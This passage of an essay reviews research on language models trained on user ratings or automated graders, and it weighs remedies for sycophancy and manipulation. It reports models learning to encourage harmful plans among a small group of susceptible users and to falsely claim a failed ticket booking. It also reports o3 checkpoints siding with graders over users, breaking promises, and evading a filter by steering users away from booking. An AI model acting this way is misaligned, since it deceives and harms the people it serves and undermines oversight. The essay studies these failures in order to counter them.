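Training an agent on users' ratings gives it more opportunity to exploit individuals. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users told a chatbot that they felt tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them.

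Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions often implied that these users were gullible, but the model also learned to target them without this hint. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original, probably because few test questions resembled messages from the targeted users.

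This is the business-plan example with one susceptible user in fifty. The agent needed only a behaviour model linking certain cues to approval, not a representation of anyone's beliefs. The experiment shows that an agent can learn in training to target even a small group of users who reward harmful encouragement, if it has some way to recognise them. It doesn't measure how many real people would reward such encouragement, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each kind of advice.

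In another setting, a booking tool failed and users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that it had booked the ticket, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. The false claim about the booking could fool any user, because the model only had to know that users couldn't see the error.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. This suggests that training on such ratings could reward some conversations that leave people worse off. However, the study measured the potential for harm more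 than harm itself, and it doesn't show that Claude singles out susceptible users.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. Participants who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Sycophancy also increased their trust in the model.

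To test how models use information about a listener, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim and designed to invite agreement. They gave these to 14 models, with and without a paragraph describing the user, and counted how often a model failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. Adding the right user's profile raised this rate by an average of 7 percentage points. Another user's profile made little difference, so the increase came from information about the particular listener. The rate rose for all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

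Chatbots that remember users may have a similar problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) finds more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that simply receive the earlier conversations. The step that extracts memories from those conversations accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

### Siding with the grader

In much of today's training, an automated grader, rather than a user, scores the model's work, for example by running tests on its code. A model that learns what the grader rewards may pursue that even when users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

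Such examples are suggestive, but a model may suspect that a grader mentioned in its prompt is part of a test. The researchers therefore changed what models believed by training them on invented articles, memos and other documents. They made two copies of each model. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code, $f$, and that users or developers preferred the opposite style, $\neg f$. The other copy's documents reversed the two. If $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party, the measure is

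$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If a model uses style $f$ 80% of the time when the grader prefers it and 30% of the time when the other party prefers it, the gap is 50 points. The gap is negative for a model that follows the other party's preferences.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), averages the results over 14 coding tests. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional EU law. The gaps between those three parties changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two.

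In a further experiment, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

| What the documents said | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

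The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make it dishonest. But the model broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty, even though it also believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward.

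Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users sometimes appeared to favour the grader. On one coding style, the grader gap for the open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points to 86 after training in which it learned to cheat for reward. The o3 results come from one run and concern versions that OpenAI hadn't yet trained for safety, so they can't show how a released model would behave.

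These results show that an agent can have an accurate model of whoever scores it and use that model against the person it is working for. The argument for modelling people doesn't distinguish between these two listeners, so Premise 4 could fail even if the agent never learns how to manipulate a user.

### Rating advice after the facts are known

A user who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the agent can influence that guess. As in the decision measure of usefulness, $R(a_u,s)$ is how well the listener's action after message $u$ turns out in state $s$. Let $b_u(s)$ be the probability the listener gives to that state after the message, and $P(s)$ its actual probability. The two possible ratings are roughly

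$$V_{\text{now}} = \sum_s b_u(s)\,R(a_u,s), \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \sum_s P(s)\,R(a_u,s).$$

An agent can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by making the listener too optimistic, but it can raise $V_{\text{later}}$ only by getting the listener to make a better choice.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *RLHS*. A shopping chatbot advised simulated customers, who rated the advice only after a language model had simulated what they would discover after buying. In a test with 200 people, the researchers compared this chatbot with one trained on immediate ratings. They scored the benefit to the customer as −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

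| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the facts, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This study provides the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because it measured whether real people made better decisions. But the products had a few fixed features, and each customer had a clear requirement. Someone deciding whether to leave a job may not find out for years whether the advice was good, and will never see how the alternative would have turned out.

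The same problem appears on a small scale in the shopping study. People who bought nothing learned nothing more before giving their second rating, so ratings of this kind can penalise a chatbot for selling someone the wrong television, but not for talking them out of the right one. Similarly, they would discourage a booking agent from lying about a ticket, since the user would eventually notice, but might not discourage it from talking the user out of the trip.

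### Rewarding outcomes and checking claims

When someone knows the right answer, training can reward correctness instead of approval. Wen and colleagues tried this on both of their tasks. The models answered correctly more often, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often than those of models trained for approval. In the programming task, evaluators also became better at judging when to be confident. But on the reading questions, the models' explanations were often unconvincing, and many evaluators said they were unsure. The reward depended only on the chosen answer, not on how well the model explained it. Training of this kind can therefore produce honest advice that people don't follow.

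Training on outcomes also works only as well as the check on those outcomes. Højmark and colleagues suspect that such training is the main cause of reward-seeking, because tracking the grader helps in almost any task. If the tests for a program miss a fault, a model optimizing to pass them gains no reward by fixing it. AssistanceZero, which was rewarded for matching the real plan, avoided this problem.

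Another option is to have a second model check the first. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version they tried was reliable. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to change its harmful advice, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data.

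An opponent in a debate can learn to expose new tactics, which a fixed filter can't do. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debate training stopped a mathematics solver from exploiting its judge, although the critics learned tricks of their own. Debate also needs a judge who wants the truth. If the easily flattered man with the business plan is the judge, both debaters may do best by praising his plan.

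Shapira and colleagues propose adding a penalty on agreement to the reward, and they derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. To apply it, someone has to know when the user is wrong, because a general penalty would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The penalty also doesn't reduce the original level of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues tested models before any training on approval and found that they already deferred to claims in the prompt.

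### Withholding information about the listener

An agent that can't identify susceptible people can't treat them differently. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. In the business-plan example, removing information about users would make honesty the chatbot's best strategy again, provided most users prefer honesty. But the models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to mislead their evaluators even though the evaluators were anonymous to them.

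Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers withhold user profiles, or summarise them differently, when a task calls for correcting the user. Their results imply that this would reduce sycophancy in most of the models they tested, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning about the user in other ways. Even without a profile, long conversations with personal content increased inappropriate agreement by about two percentage points. To prevent this, a developer would have to make the model ignore much of what the user had said.

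Removing an agent's model of the listener would also make the agent less helpful. Suppose a patient refuses a vaccine because she wrongly thinks it contains live virus. Someone selling a worthless alternative can use knowledge of that belief to frighten her further, but a doctor can use it to correct her. Without that knowledge, the doctor can only give her general information, which may not mention live virus at all. Similarly, the assistant that Zeng and colleagues trained to predict its user's replies would lose the benefit of those predictions.

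An agent can use information about a person without agreeing with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in some models, but argues that a chatbot can recognise someone's political views and still introduce others, or take account of their self-image and still offer criticism. The tiny effect of profiles on Claude 4.6 Opus suggests that this is possible. Withholding a profile only when the user is mistaken would sacrifice less than never using one, but a mistaken user may also be the one who most needs a tailored explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often models wrongly agreed, but not how well they explained corrections, so it is unknown how much worse the explanations would be without the profile.
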